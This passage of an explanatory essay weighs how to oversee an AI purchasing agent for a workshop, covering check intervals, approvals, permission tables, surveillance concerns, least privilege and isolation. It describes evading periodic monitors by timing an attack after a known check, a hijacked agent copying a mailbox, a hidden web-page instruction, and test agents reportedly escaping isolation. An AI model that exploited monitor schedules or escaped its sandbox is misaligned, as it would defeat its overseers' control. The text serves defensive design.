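A slow response can cancel the benefit of quick detection. If the workshop's owner took 13 days to act on each alert, the extra damage would average λ × d × 13, or $32.50 a day, about ten times the entire cost of checking at the best interval. More frequent checks would not reduce that amount. Airports had a similar problem with a different vetting system. *Airport workers got security badges before TSA completed background checks, watchdog finds* (Newhouse, 2026) reports that some workers kept active badges for months despite disqualifying security notices.

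The government has also kept some of its older checks. DCSA stopped offering routine reinvestigations at the end of June 2026, but it still requires contractors' cleared staff to complete a full questionnaire every five years (DCSA, 2026). New applicants still go through an investigation before they receive a clearance. According to the Performance Accountability Council, initial investigations for high-risk positions took 82 days on average in the spring of 2026, nearly as long as the purchasing agent's whole job. Many people start work sooner on the basis of a preliminary check.

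### Damage that happens at once

The interval formula assumes that damage builds up steadily until someone finds the fault. A payment to a thief does all its damage at once. If each fault also causes an immediate loss of L dollars, the cost becomes

cost per day = c/T + λL + λdT/2

The new term does not contain T, so later checking cannot reduce it. The owner has to reduce L with a limit set in advance, or stop the payment before it is sent.

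A check before an action is worth making if it costs less than the loss it prevents on average. That average is s × p × L, where p is the chance that the action is harmful, s is the chance that the check catches a harmful action, and L is the loss the action would cause if it went ahead. Suppose an email asks the workshop to change a supplier's bank details. Suppose also that one such request in 100 is fraudulent, a phone call to the supplier exposes 90% of the frauds, and a successful fraud would divert $2,000 before the real supplier complained. The call prevents an average loss of 0.9 × 0.01 × $2,000, or $18, so it is worth making if it takes $5 of someone's time.

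For a routine $480 order with a 1 in 10,000 chance of fraud, an equally good check would prevent an average loss of about 4 cents. Software should make that check, because a person's time costs too much.

Periodic checks can miss damage that takes only minutes. A hijacked agent might copy the whole mailbox in ten minutes, and an hourly check would fall within that window only one time in six. An attacker who knows the schedule can start just after a check and have a full hour before the next one, instead of half an hour on average. The owner can make this harder by varying the times of the checks.

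### Dividing the checks for the workshop

The owner can divide the checks by what happens if an action goes wrong. If nobody can undo the action and the loss would be serious, the owner should forbid it, limit it or approve it beforehand. If someone can undo it but the damage builds up within minutes, a program should watch the agent and be able to pause it. If the damage builds up over days, a person can review the records at the interval given by the formula.

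Which early checks the owner needs to repeat depends on how quickly the underlying facts change. The workshop's ownership rarely changes, so one check and a duty to report a sale are enough. A model changes at a definite moment, so the owner should repeat the mock orders then and require the vendor to announce updates. People in the clearance system are also asked to report their own problems before an alert reveals them. Because people and vendors sometimes fail to report, the owner still needs an occasional check that doesn't depend on them.

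| Permission | Settle before the job | Check before the action | Check afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read email | Give the agent a separate mailbox for suppliers | Nothing | A program pauses the agent if it reads or copies messages in bulk |
| Send email | List the suppliers' addresses | The owner approves any new address | The owner reads a few messages each week |
| Buy returnable goods by card | Set the limit per order and a total budget | The card company checks the limits, and software checks the order book | The owner reads the orders daily |
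| Buy timber cut to size | Set the same limits | The owner approves each order | Staff compare the delivery with the order |
| Edit prices and notes in supplier records | Keep earlier versions | Nothing | The bookkeeper looks at the changes weekly |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Give the agent no right to do it | The bookkeeper calls a number already on file | The bookkeeper confirms that the supplier received the next payment |

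The owner's main mailbox needs more caution than its everyday contents suggest, because anyone who can read it can often request password resets for other accounts and use the links that arrive. A separate mailbox for suppliers removes that risk from day 1, whereas a monitor would have to detect the theft while it was happening.

The card is easier to control because the card company can refuse a payment and the workshop can return most goods. Even if a faulty agent placed three bad orders of $480 a day, the best interval between the owner's reviews would be about 18 hours, and a daily review would cost only about 4% more.

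Some facts in a supplier record change often, and others rarely do. The agent can update a price, and the bookkeeper can restore the old one if the update is wrong. A thief's account number in the record is more dangerous because every later payment to that supplier goes to the thief and looks routine. Bank details change so rarely that confirming each change by phone takes little effort.

### Objections to constant checking

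Checking would delay the agent even if it cost little. If software took five seconds to check each of the 3,600 actions, the delays would total five hours over the 90 days. If each of the day's 40 actions waited 20 minutes for the owner's approval, the waits would total more than 13 hours a day. False alarms add to the delays and, as with banks' alerts, can teach people to ignore the real ones.

Surveillance is a more serious objection. A monitor that reads everything an agent does also collects a good deal of information about the people around the agent. The workshop's log would reveal its prices, which employees asked for materials and when the owner was away. Government employees with clearances sign forms that authorise checks on them, but a timber merchant who emails the workshop hasn't agreed to let the agent's vendor analyse the message.

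In *Beyond Static Identity* (2026), Kroll, which sells security services, recommends continuously scoring the behaviour of users, devices and agents. It also concedes that such programmes should collect as little data as possible, replace names with pseudonyms and involve a person in important access decisions. These are good safeguards, but the company running the monitor can weaken them later.

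Monitoring programmes also tend to grow. The Department of Defense's programme began with criminal and terrorism checks, and checks on suspicious financial activity and foreign travel were to follow. In 2021, officials were also discussing social media checks. The government plans to extend continuous vetting to low-risk jobs from September 2027. Each addition may be reasonable, but someone who accepted the original checks might not have accepted all the later ones.

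Whoever runs the monitor also gains power over the people who depend on the agent. A vendor that can pause the workshop's agent can stop the workshop's purchasing, and one faulty update to the monitor could stop purchasing for thousands of customers. If the vendor also ran a marketplace, it could treat purchases from competing merchants as suspicious.

The owner could avoid some of this by running the monitor on the workshop's own computer and deleting most of the log after a month. The monitor would then lack the pooled data that helps a large vendor notice small changes quickly. A compromise is to send the vendor only counts, such as the number of orders and new addresses, and keep the messages at the workshop. The vendor's monitor could also be allowed to pause the agent for an hour, but only the owner could revoke the agent's access.

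### Objections to relying on the first check

The main weakness of a check at the start is that its evidence goes out of date. Suppose the vendor changes the model at random times, on average every 45 days. The chance of no change in 90 days is e^(−90/45), or about 14%, so on day 90 the results of the original mock orders would probably describe a model the vendor no longer uses. Running 10,000 mock orders instead of 200 would give the owner better evidence about the old model but none about its replacement.

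The agent's notes, tools and incoming email will change even if the model version is fixed. A first check also can't cover tasks that nobody has thought of yet. A test with hinges and packaging is weak evidence of how the agent will respond when a merchant goes bankrupt and five strangers offer to take over the merchant's contracts.

This doesn't justify monitoring everything. The owner can repeat the mock orders and watch payments without letting anyone read the whole mailbox, which would be the most intrusive kind of surveillance. These checks would address much of the problem of outdated evidence, but they would miss a confidential file sent in an otherwise ordinary email.

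### Narrow permissions and isolation

A third option is to limit what the agent can misuse. Bengio and colleagues begin their ten principles for managing agents with "least privilege", the long-standing security rule that a program should have only the access its task requires. They also recommend confining agents to controlled environments so that mistakes don't spread.

Narrower permissions reduce d, the damage per day, and L, the immediate loss. In the earlier example, cutting the possible damage from $50,000 to $500 a day lengthened the best interval between checks from 3 hours to 1.3 days and lowered the total cost of checks and damage from about $32 a day to about $3. Narrower permissions also leave fewer actions to monitor, so the owner gets fewer false alarms and the monitor collects less information about other people.

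Kroll argues that AI has shortened the time between a break-in and the resulting harm to almost nothing. The company uses this to support behavioural monitoring, but it supports narrow permissions at least as well. A monitor can respond only after unusual behaviour begins, and by then a fast attack may be over. If a card cannot pay more than $500, that limit applies however quickly the attacker moves.

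The workshop could go further and split the job in two. One agent would read email and suppliers' websites but have no card. It would pass a product number and a quantity to a simple ordering program, which would have the card but read nothing from outside. A hidden instruction on a web page could then cause the wrong hinges to be ordered, but it could not make the ordering program pay a stranger.

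This design leaves some orders to the owner, because the ordering program could not handle a supplier that wants a deposit or offers a substitute. If that happened too often, the owner might give the agent the card after all, much as programmers wrote broad rules to avoid Claude Code's prompts. Narrow permissions also suit a purchasing agent, which can do most of its work with a short list of suppliers, better than a general assistant, which may need a different set of accounts every day. The assistant could receive access for one task at a time, though someone or something would have to decide what each task required.

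Isolation can also fail. OpenAI's test agents escaped through an unknown flaw, and Anthropic's had an internet connection that was supposed to be closed. The workshop's limits could also fail without anyone noticing, for example if the card company issued a replacement card without the $500 limit. The owner could test the limits once a month, and after any change to the card or the software, by trying to place a $501 order and send a message to an address that isn't on the list. If either goes through, the owner should stop the agent until the limit works again.
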